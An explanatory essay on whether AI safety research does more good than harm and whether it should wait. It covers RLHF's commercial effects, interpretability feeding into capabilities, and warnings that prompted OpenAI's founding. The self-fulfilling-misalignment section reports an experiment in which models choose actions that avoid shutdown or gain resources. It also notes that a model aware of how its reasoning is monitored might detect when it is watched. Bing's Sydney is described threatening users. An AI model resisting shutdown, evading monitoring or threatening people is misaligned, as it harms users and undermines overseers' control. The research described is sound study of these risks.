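# Whether today's AI safety research helps or harms, and whether it should wait

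## Whether safety research helps, and when to do it

AI safety research is technical work meant to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. People who take this risk seriously disagree about whether today's research reduces it at all, and whether the same people and money would reduce it more if the work were done later.

The catastrophe they have in mind is usually loss of control, in which AI systems come to pursue aims that nobody intended, people can no longer correct them or switch them off, and humanity ends up extinct or permanently without power over its own future. People disagree about how plausible this is. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review covering AI systems that act on their own over many steps, finds such scenarios only weakly plausible so far and recommends continued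 monitoring and research. According to the same review, the Korea AI Safety Institute counts loss of control within its mandate, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation works mainly on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Four kinds of research come up throughout the debate. Research on training methods tries to make a system do what its developers intend. Interpretability research tries to understand what happens inside a trained network, which looks like an enormous table of numbers. Evaluations test what a system can do and how it behaves. Theory is mathematical and conceptual work on what would make a system safe and how a system that looks safe might fail. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead divides the field by stage into assessing risks, building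 trustworthy systems, and keeping control of them.

Governments also face a timing question, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed.

### Sign, expected value and deadline

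A simple gardening example is enough to define the terms. On the first of May, a gardener is deciding whether to cover her tomato plants for the month. She thinks there is a 30% chance of frost. The covers will save ten plants if there is a frost, but the damp under them will rot two if there isn't.

The *sign* of an action is positive if its total effect is better than that of not taking it, and negative if it is worse. Covering the bed turns out positive if there is a frost and negative if there is none, and on the first of May she cannot know which will happen. But she can work out the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Here that is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 plants, so the covers are worth laying even though they will probably do harm. Conversely, an action that will probably help can have a negative expected value if it carries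 a small chance of a very large loss. When people argue about the sign of safety research, they usually mean the sign of its expected value, which depends on how large the help and the harm would be as well as how likely each is.

The *counterfactual effect* of an action is the difference it makes, given what others would have done without it. Suppose there is an even chance that a neighbour would lay the same covers if the gardener didn't. Then half the time the gardener's work changes nothing, and its expected value falls to 0.8 plants.

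Her *deadline* is the night of the frost, because covers laid the next morning would be too late to save the plants. She does not know when that night will come. For safety research, the deadline is the unknown date after which further research can no longer prevent the catastrophe.

### Three arguments

The argument from unknown sign holds that nobody can tell whether present safety research does more good than harm, and that this removes the reason for doing it. Applied to safety research, it runs:

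- U1. Concern for everyone's welfare, however distant in time and space, is a reason to do a piece of research only if there are grounds to expect its total consequences to be better than those of not doing it.
- U2. When people's picture of two actions' consequences is coarse enough, they have no grounds to expect either action to come out better, or to expect a tie.
- U3. People's picture of the total consequences of doing safety research, and of leaving it undone, is that coarse.
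- Conclusion: concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to do safety research.

The premises follow DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), which applies the argument to any two actions. DiGiovanni bases U3 mainly on unawareness, the fact that many of the possibilities that matter have never occurred to anyone. The conclusion gives no reason to avoid safety research either, and it does not affect reasons that don't depend on adding up consequences across the whole future, such as honesty or compassion.

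Claiming that nobody can know whether safety research helps or harms is also different from claiming that it harms. *Quotes*, a compilation of recent discussions of how safety work may backfire, includes an argument that research on problems company leaders and policymakers already recognise has "low or even negative expected value". The reasoning is that solving those problems brings forward the release of dangerous systems while obscure problems stay unsolved. People who argue this think they can predict the effect of some research, and they predict that it will be bad.

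The argument from predictable sign takes the opposite view of what people can know:

- F1. An action is worth taking, compared with doing nothing, if its expected value is positive on the best estimates available.
- F2. For some safety projects, people can estimate the foreseeable effects well enough to say that the benefits outweigh the harms.
- F3. The effects that nobody can foresee do not reverse this verdict, because on present knowledge they are as likely to add to the good as to subtract from it.
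- Conclusion: some present safety research is worth doing.

Few people lay out the argument in steps like these, but its parts have well-known defenders, several of whom DiGiovanni quotes and answers. Gregory Lewis supports something like F2. Forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, and Lewis expects similar reasoning to give better-than-nothing guesses about which actions tend to do good. The philosopher William MacAskill defends the idea behind F3. He argues that any action might do harm through remote and unlikely chains of events, but that the chance of doing more good than expected cancels this out, which leaves the effects we can estimate. F3 is the hardest premise to defend, because it requires possibilities that nobody has described to balance out.

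The argument for waiting can grant all of this. Its complaint is about the date:

- W1. Research on how to control a system achieves more when researchers know in detail how that system works and have good tools for studying it.
- W2. Researchers will know more about advanced AI, and have better tools, later than they do now.
- W3. People can save the effort they do not spend now, for instance as invested money, and spend it then.
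- W4. "Later" still falls before the deadline.
- Conclusion: the same effort would do more to prevent the catastrophe if people spent it later.

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued for waiting, most directly in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, where he writes that knowing the details "has usually been the key to controlling past systems". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he accepts that there can be exceptions but puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is one. The philosopher Toby Ord took a partly similar view in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, but he favoured early work on choosing a direction and building the field.

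W4 matters more than its length suggests, as the gardener example shows. Suppose a reliable forecast will reach the gardener before the end of the month. If she waits for it, she can lay the covers only on the night they are needed, which saves ten plants when there is a frost and rots none when there is not. Her expected gain nearly doubles, from 1.6 plants to 3. But a frost might strike before the forecast arrives. If that happens in a fraction *q* of the cases in which there is a frost, her expected gain from waiting is 3 × (1 − *q*) plants, which is more than she gains by covering now only if *q* is below about 47%.

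Opinions about AI timelines have changed a lot. In 2014 Ord relied on expert surveys that put most of the risk about 25 to 35 years away. In November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that 2027 will likely bring AI systems so good at research that a company would rather rely on them alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress by much. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that the evidence is too thin to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that plans should reflect that uncertainty. If the 2027 forecasts are right, anyone who wants to wait for better-understood systems may have only months to do so.

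### Why the doubts are independent

A person could decide to do no safety research this year because they can't tell whether it helps or harms, or because they think it should wait. These are separate arguments, and a person can accept one and reject the other. The *List of arguments against working on AI safety*, a page of a personal wiki, puts them under different headings. One covers harmful side effects, and the other covers the complaint that the work is unproductive until there are advanced systems to test it on.

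Ord's 2014 essay accepts much of the argument for waiting without doubting that safety research helps. His reason for putting research off is that it would be worth more later, which presupposes that it helps, and research worth a tenth as much now as later is still worth something. Hanson's case for waiting also doesn't require early research to be harmful or its effects to be unknowable. It would be enough for the research to be a poor use of money that could be earning a return.

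DiGiovanni supplies the opposite combination. Claiming that effort does more good later means comparing the total consequences of two courses of action, and U2 and an equally coarse picture of those courses together rule out that comparison. DiGiovanni therefore denies that leaving the problem to better-informed successors escapes the difficulty, but names saving resources as the natural choice for a reader who accepts the reasoning about coarse pictures and still thinks some cautious options survive it. At full strength, then, the argument from unknown sign does not support waiting, and it removes one of the reasons for waiting. A milder doubt could be a reason to wait if a few years of evidence would resolve it, as the coming forecast would resolve the gardener's.

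The argument that it is possible to predict whether safety research helps or harms contradicts the argument that it is not. The first argument is compatible with waiting, because it compares doing the research with not doing it, rather than with doing the same research at another time.

### "Worse than 51/49"

Some people in the field, as well as its critics, doubt that safety research does more good than harm. Holden Karnofsky cofounded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, and was working at the AI company Anthropic when Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025. The organisation 80,000 Hours published the interview as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Wiblin asked whether someone on a well-defined safety project could be at least 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to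 think it's worse than 51/49."

The remark has since circulated without its context. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026), for example, opens with it but leaves out the exchange that led up to it. In the interview, Karnofsky was talking about people who hope to improve the future over billions of years, and he thought anyone confident of succeeding was mistaken. A promising line of research might draw people away from another that would have worked, make them think the problem was solved, or give a malicious group firmer control of its AI systems. He even wondered whether lasting human control over AI would be good. He applied the same standard to malaria bed nets, and put the odds that their overall effect on all future generations is good very close to even too.

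Wiblin replied that over 20 to 50 years he would put interpretability, alignment and security work nearer 60/40, though most of it would probably make no difference either way. Karnofsky said he would probably agree that such odds become more reasonable as the scope narrows. He put the chance of doing good at slightly over 50%, so by "worse than 51/49" he did not mean that he expected harm, and he called AI safety a great cause to work in.

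The remark is weak support for the argument from unknown sign, which says that no such number is justified. It is closer to the argument from predictable sign, but with a very thin margin. If the possible good and the possible harm are equally large, odds of 51 to 49 give an expected value of 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, or one fiftieth of what is at stake. When the stake is the future of humanity, a fiftieth is a great deal, and this is roughly how Karnofsky defends working on the problem. But if the harm is just 5% larger than the good, the expected value becomes 0.51 − 0.49 × 1.05, which is slightly below zero. Schmied is more hopeful about the record so far, putting the chance that safety efforts have done more good than harm at about 60%, and adds that this estimate would shift easily.

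Wiblin then suggested that doubling every kind of safety work at once would be more than 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that it probably would be, because the noise shrinks as the sample grows. If each project has a 51% chance of doing good, all the effects are the same size, and the projects succeed or fail independently, then a thousand projects have about a 73% chance of doing more good than harm overall, and ten thousand have about a 98% chance.

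Errors average out across projects only if they are independent, and only some of Karnofsky's worries involve independent errors. In one of his examples, a researcher annoys the wrong person at the wrong time, which spoils one project. But if lasting human control is itself a mistake, or if safety work in general makes people careless, the error affects all ten thousand projects, and adding more would not average it out.

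## Harm from making AI more useful and easier to release

Some of the errors that would not average out across many projects arise when safety research succeeds. A technique that makes an AI system do what people want also makes the system more valuable to its developer, and developers are more willing to release a system that looks safe. Either effect could reduce safety by more than the technique improves it.

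### From usefulness to faster development

Suppose researchers find a way to stop a language model from ignoring instructions and inventing facts. Customers no longer have to check its work line by line, so more of them pay for it. The revenue, and the prospect of more, attracts investors. The developer spends their money on chips and staff, rivals do the same to keep up, and the next generation of systems arrives sooner. If those systems are dangerous, researchers have less time to solve the other safety problems.

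Safety research can speed up AI development without giving AI systems new abilities. A model that can write a working program but usually does something else is worth little, and a technique that gets it to write the program whenever someone asks makes it worth a lot.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models part of this chain mathematically. Firms that build products on a language model bear costs when it behaves unsafely, so they will pay more for access to a safer one, which gives the provider a commercial reason to invest in safety even if nobody forces it to. That strengthens the link between safety and revenue. It also reduces the counterfactual effect of outside researchers, because developers would probably have eventually made any improvement that customers pay for. The researchers' effect is to bring forward the improvement and the investment that follows it.

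### Research that brings about a release

Safety research can also do harm without attracting investment. Developers sometimes hold back a system because it seems too risky, then release it once the risk looks acceptable. Research that removes only part of the risk can therefore lead them to release a system they would otherwise have withheld.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. A developer has built a system that has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe if released. Safety research would cut the chance to 15%, and the developer would then certainly release the system. Without the research, the developer would release it with probability *q*. Assume for now that the system does no harm while it stays unreleased. The total risk is then:

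- without the research, 0.3 × *q*
- with the research, 0.15

The research raises the total risk when 0.3*q* is below 0.15, or when *q* is below one half. If the chance of release without the research was 20%, the research raises the total risk from 6% to 15%, but if the chance was 90%, the research lowers it from 27% to 15%. In general, the break-even value of *q* is the risk after the research divided by the risk before it, so research that removes a third of the risk raises the total risk unless release was already at least two-thirds likely.

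Assuming that an unreleased system does no harm favors the pessimists' case, because the developer will usually keep working on it or a rival will release something similar. If holding back leads to a later release with a 10% risk, the total risk without the research is 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), and the research does harm only when *q* is below a quarter. If whatever replaces the withheld system carries a risk of 15% or more, the research cannot raise the total risk.

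So a lot depends on how willing developers are to release systems with known problems. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that solving legible problems, meaning those that company leaders and policymakers can understand, brings forward dangerous releases. The argument assumes that *q* is fairly low, since Dai expects leaders and policymakers to hold a system back while legible problems remain open. Dai therefore concludes that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

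Some people who replied to Dai doubted that leaders would hold back. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". An offensive chatbot is weak evidence about what a company would do with a system it believed might kill everyone. But Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* predicts that AI companies will impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year. If companies will tolerate risks that large, *q* is high, and the research in the illustration is worth doing.

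Another commenter distrusted the form of Dai's argument, which advises against doing something good because other people will respond badly, and suggested working on the bad response instead. Dai answered that the same reasoning would excuse capabilities research, since a more capable system also does damage only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the harm outweighs the good in either case, which still depends on *q* and on how much of the risk the research removes.

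### Partial solutions and misjudged risks

The illustration assumes the research halves the risk. That is plausible if a system has many possible failures and each improvement removes some of them. The remaining failures may also become milder. If they are a third less harmful on average, a 15% chance of them is as bad as a 10% chance of the original ones, and the break-even value of *q* falls from a half to a third.

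Safety may instead be all-or-nothing. Perhaps a system either has a flaw that will lead it to seize control or does not, and fixing its lesser faults does not remove that flaw. Suppose a project makes a system pleasant and reliable enough in ordinary use to be released, but lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 30% to 28%. The project then does harm unless the release was at least 93% likely without it. A project that supplies the missing piece of the solution and lowers the risk to 2% does good if the release was more than about 7% likely without it. All-or-nothing safety therefore makes partial work look much worse, at least when each release is judged separately. This calculation leaves out any help that partial work gives to whoever finds the missing piece.

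Safety research can be harmful if it leads a developer to underestimate a system's risk, but it is more valuable if the developer was already underestimating that risk. Suppose a developer releases any system whose risk it believes to be below 5%, and research lowers one system's risk from 30% to 15%. If the developer's estimates are accurate, it withholds the system with or without the research, so the research makes no difference to the total risk. If the research also removes the symptoms that the developer uses to judge risk, the developer may come to believe that the risk is only 3%. It then releases the system, and the total risk rises from zero to 15%. But if the developer had believed all along that the risk was 3%, it would have released the system even without the research, so the research halves the total risk from 30% to 15%.

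Redwood Research expects such misjudgements to be common under regulation. If a law requires companies to show that their risk is below some threshold, Redwood predicts that the assessments will be wrong, rather than that the threshold will be too high. A company might also judge the risk correctly and release anyway, because it keeps the profits while everyone shares the danger.

Developers decide how powerful a system to build as well as whether to release it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by the political scientist Robert Trager and colleagues in which companies trade safety against performance. A safety breakthrough makes a system of any given performance safer, but companies respond by building riskier, higher-performing systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole gain in safety. In this model, safety research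 does the most good when companies are so reckless that they are already building the most powerful systems they can, because they can't increase performance any further and every safety improvement lowers the risk.

Safety improvements could also leave the world in more danger than before, which is worse than having their whole benefit cancelled out. Modeling Cooperation notes that the model can produce a net increase in risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are very unlikely to hold in practice. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models races between states and finds that a net increase can arise under less unusual conditions. States in this model can also wait before using a technology, and making it somewhat safer can persuade a state to use a dangerous version that it would otherwise have avoided. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements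 always reduce the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a related result by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which two competing firms keep racing forever if the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not if it is high. All of these results come from models, and how far real companies respond in this way is an open question.

### Training on human feedback

People who debate these effects often discuss *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text on the internet, so it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. RLHF then uses people's judgements to train the model to give the answers they want.

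Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's model GPT-3, with a team of about 40 contractors. It has three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. The model produces several answers to each of another 33,000 prompts, and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer.
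3. The language model answers a further 31,000 prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt contained worked examples.

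The contractors were judging how well each model did what OpenAI's customers had asked for. The small model did this better without becoming more knowledgeable than one more than a hundred times its size. RLHF made the models worse on several standard tests, and Ouyang and colleagues had to mix some of the original training text back in to undo most of the damage. The reinforcement learning for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into training GPT-3. The team concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users "more so than a 100x model size increase", and that spending on the alignment of existing models was, for the moment, a better investment than training larger ones. The team welcomed this result because it gave companies a reason to adopt the method, but that is also a reason for anyone concerned about the speed of AI development to worry about it.

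In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, and said they could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster. Microsoft and Google were soon competing to put chatbots into their own products.

### Christiano's defence and the replies

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 and led the team until he left at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that the work had done more good than harm.

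Christiano argues that RLHF was useful mostly as a first step, because researchers learn more about how training on human judgement will fail by building and studying such a system than by speculating. Several methods intended for AI systems whose work is too hard for people to check also rely on learning from human judgements. One is debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge. If he is right, partial work is valuable largely because of the later work it makes possible, which the calculation for a single release leaves out.

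Christiano thought that RLHF mattered little to AI companies' revenue. He argued that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was commercially important. Safety researchers were also a small fraction of the people working on AI, and they were not trying to speed it up. He made a "wild" guess that his own work at OpenAI had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He added that avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, making the change faster and more abrupt once they realized what it could do.

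Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT had just shown the opposite. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that the chatbot's success had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon. GPT-3 had been out for well over a year, and apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, no laboratory focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF pipeline. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was free and easy to use, its underlying model was better than GPT-3, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He expected a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

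The evidence from 2022 partly supports each of them. Ouyang and colleagues tested models trained only on the written demonstrations. The contractors ranked these models above GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt, but below models trained with all three steps. So imitation achieves part of what RLHF does. The comparison could not show how much the rest is worth to a company that has to keep its chatbot from embarrassing it in public.

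Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they put numbers on their claims. Habryka estimated total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure, and guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought transformative AI closer by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI and more companies to join the race. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. These are guesses, but neither man thought RLHF had brought transformative AI closer by years.

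Another critic argued that the work could not have been good, whatever the answer about ChatGPT. On this argument, Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner is a real effect, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right that the dilemma fails, but if getting the knowledge sooner counts as a benefit, then getting the products sooner counts as a harm. He cannot dismiss only the harm on the grounds that others would have developed RLHF anyway.

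He also conceded two points in the discussion. First, he had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred. Researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and worked on approaches that suited the models they had. Second, he thought a better argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train language models in the first place, a complaint that also applies to their part in founding AI companies.

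Microsoft's chatbot for its search engine Bing, known as Sydney, was released in February 2023 and became notorious for threatening and insulting users. Habryka took it as a test of Christiano's claim about imitation. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, and Habryka judged that the result was not a viable product. Others blamed poor training, and pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in a way that earlier models trained without RLHF did not. So it remains unclear from Sydney how much difference RLHF made. Sydney is better evidence about what companies are willing to release, because one of the world's largest put out a chatbot that was plainly not ready.

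Training on human preferences has since become a standard stage in building chatbots. That fits Christiano's view that companies were bound to adopt it, but we can't tell from this how much sooner they did so because of safety researchers. The debate is now about whether the research led where he hoped. In 2025 Dai granted that problems with today's models may have to be solved before the harder ones, but asked whether there were more obscure problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. A commenter on the same post called RLHF the central example of progress on visible problems that makes the hidden ones worse.

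### Understanding networks, and improving them

Interpretability research could have harmful side effects even though it aims to understand a network rather than change it, because engineers who understand a machine can usually improve it. In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked whether researchers should publish their work on *mechanistic interpretability*, which tries to break down what a trained network does into steps that people can follow. They thought it depended on how much a result would help safety compared with capabilities, and suggested showing the riskiest results only to a small circle at first. They also suspected that as interpretability becomes more useful for safety, it becomes more useful for capabilities too. If so, it may have had no harmful side effects up to then only because it was not yet good enough to be useful for anything.

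A new design for language models was one of the things that prompted the question. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every word in a text with every other. When a text is ten times longer, attention needs about a hundred times the computation. State space models avoid this by reading a text in sequence and keeping a running summary, but they had been worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) investigated why.

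Fu and colleagues used two small tests closely connected with Anthropic's interpretability research. That research had traced much of a transformer's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt to a simple operation, finding an earlier occurrence of something and copying what came after it. In one test, a model sees a string of symbols and has to recall which symbol followed a special marker. Attention scored 100%, while two existing state space models scored 36% and 7%. In the other, the model sees pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and has to give the right number when one of the letters comes up again. The two state space models did better on this test but still fell short. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models were bad at remembering particular items and at comparing items across a text, and they built a new component, H3, to do both. H3 scored 100% on the first test and 99.8%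 on the second.

The improvement carried over to real text. On perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), a transformer scored 20.6, an older state space model 24.9 and the H3 model 21.0. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer, and hybrids of this kind could generate text 2.4 times as fast as transformers. This is a documented case of interpretability research leading to a capability improvement, and others followed. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023) describes its tests for new designs as partly "inspired by mechanistic interpretability", and *Zoology* (2023) uses the name "mechanistic design" for turning findings about how networks work into new architectures.

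It is unclear whether these designs made advanced AI arrive any sooner. In the comments on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a LessWrong discussion of H3, Chan argued that no advance of this kind had been used in the best models or kept its advantage as models grew. Most attempts to build clever structure into networks fail in the same way, because bigger models trained on more data outperform them. He cautioned that if few such advances last, researchers can infer little from the lack of harm so far about the next one, which might be very large.

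A critic in the same discussion replied that interpretability had produced just as few lasting improvements in alignment, and that far more papers had used it to improve capabilities. Since improving capabilities is easier and occupies more people, the critic expected any general insight to help capabilities first, and advised researchers to study only matters close to safety, such as what a model values. Another participant objected that one more way to make models more capable adds little if many already exist, whereas a single workable alignment method could matter a great deal in a field that has almost none. This framing is better because the harm depends on how much an insight adds to what capability researchers already have, which a count of papers doesn't measure.

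More recent writing treats practical benefits as a reason to do interpretability research. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published on a Stanford University site, credits studies of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements". These studies examined oddities such as attention sinks, which are words that receive much of a model's attention without mattering to its answer. The essay counts this work as interpretability, although much of it was informal, and urges researchers to look for methods that lead from analysis to improvement. Under this broader definition, Chan's claim of a clean record is harder to defend. But much of the work had no safety purpose, and engineers trying to improve attention would have done it anyway, so safety researchers aren't solely responsible for the improvements.

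Interpretability could also increase the use of AI without improving any model. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that AI systems cannot be used for assessments where the law requires an explanation, because people cannot explain the systems. He also thinks interpretability could help scientists understand the patterns that AI finds in DNA and proteins. Both uses would bring in revenue. In the first, the legal requirement acts as a release threshold, which interpretability research would help developers meet.

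Interpretability research has not yet opened new markets for AI. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that many findings go unused in medical AI and autonomous systems because nobody can certify that they are valid. It describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly right but impossible to compare because their methods differed. Findings that nobody can certify are unlikely to open new markets, and they are also a poor basis for deciding whether a dangerous system is safe to release.

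## Harm from attention, false reassurance and misuse

Safety research can do harm even if it never makes an AI system more useful. People who hear that AI could become extremely powerful may decide to build it. Developers train new AI systems on text that includes writing about AI systems that misbehave. People can become careless when they rely on a safeguard that works badly, and a dictator can also make use of effective safeguards.

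### Warnings that start companies

Anyone who warns about superhuman AI is claiming that it is both possible and dangerous. An ambitious listener may take in only that it is possible. Another may accept both claims and conclude that someone careful should build it before someone careless does. Either listener may start a company, which hires researchers and gives its rivals a reason to hurry.

Eliezer Yudkowsky was among the first people to take the danger seriously, and he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, according to Alton in *The end is nigh*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a February 2023 post that he thought Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at intellectual work in general). He added that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai".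 The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduces the post, treats it as a retort to Yudkowsky's criticism of AI developers, so Altman may have been exaggerating.

Emails from the time are better evidence. Many became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives* collects them. In May 2015 Altman told Musk he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it almost certainly wasn't, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI under some kind of nonprofit, and a month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In a 2016 email quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, was causing him "extreme mental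 stress". Two of OpenAI's other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship".

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years. He testified in 2026 that it had used the money to create an $800 billion company (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). In a later interview, he said that the founders of Anthropic, now a competitor, left OpenAI because they had lost trust in Altman's leadership, and that his own backing of OpenAI had ended up speeding up the AI race (The News International, 2026, *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*). His account of other people's motives needs some caution, because he runs a rival AI company and a jury had found two months before the interview that he sued OpenAI too late. His admission about his own part is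 more credible because it reflects badly on him.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Altman assumed in his email that AI was coming anyway. He wanted to build it, so he had an interest in believing this, but some of the history supports him. *Book review*, a LessWrong essay on the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, reports that the investor Peter Thiel backed DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was an unfashionable bet. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and mainstream. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017. But the same essay reports that around 2019 DeepMind underestimated the gains from training larger models and fell behind for a while. OpenAI was pursuing that approach, so without OpenAI the large language models of the 2020s would probably have come later.

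In the discussion of the emails, one commenter blamed Musk's quarrel with Google's cofounder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over future digital life. Another thought the quarrel hardly mattered, since someone as ambitious as Musk would have found some other reason to build AI himself. That is a fair objection to blaming a single conversation, but a weaker one to blaming the whole body of warnings, because Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and without such writing they might have put their ambitions into something else.

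Some people defend the outcome by saying that companies with no interest in the danger would otherwise be leading the field. That justifies the warnings only if the founders stay concerned under competition, and if their concern is worth more than the time lost. The emails are strong evidence that fear of AI influenced who founded OpenAI and when, but they don't show how many years were lost as a result, if any. The worry about drawing attention to AI also applies less to someone choosing a research project now. Investors once needed persuading that general AI was worth thinking about, but the existence of a company worth $800 billion is now enough to persuade them.

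### Stories about misaligned AI

A language model's training text includes stories about murderous computers and technical papers about how an AI might deceive its makers. When a developer asks the model to act as an AI assistant, it may base its behavior on those descriptions of AI. If so, people who write about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, are helping to create it. This effect is known as *self-fulfilling misalignment*.

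To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For the second, the team filtered out most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations to the ordinary text. These documents made up about 1% of the total. The AIs chose the misaligned action in one version's documents and the aligned action in the other's.

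The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions. The misaligned action was always tempting for a system with aims of its own, because it would help the system avoid being shut down, say, or gain resources. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the scenarios but not in the other 1,503. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Scenarios the documents covered | Scenarios they did not cover |
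|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding stories of misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices by six percentage points in scenarios that matched the stories, and did not raise it in others. Choosing at random would give a rate of 50%, so even this model had no overall preference for the misaligned action. The added text came to more than five billion tokens, far more than any research group writes.

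Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, of 14 and 18 points, which is the more worrying result. But the filter removed science fiction and general discussion of AI along with safety research, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the effect came from the research.

Tice and colleagues gave their models the kind of further training that developers give a model before release. Afterwards, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model trained on text about misaligned AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But when they added the same kind of text only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm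 remained after the further training. The models were small and answered multiple-choice questions, and the team trained each version only once, so the result may not hold for the systems that people worry about.

Even if the harm is real, avoiding discussion of the danger is a poor remedy. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, though it lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by two to four percentage points. Many of the good examples described an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it, and writing those requires discussing the danger. The case for withholding technical details is stronger. A model that has read exactly how developers monitor its reasoning might be able to tell when they are watching, and Tice and colleagues think developers may need to filter out such text.

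### False reassurance

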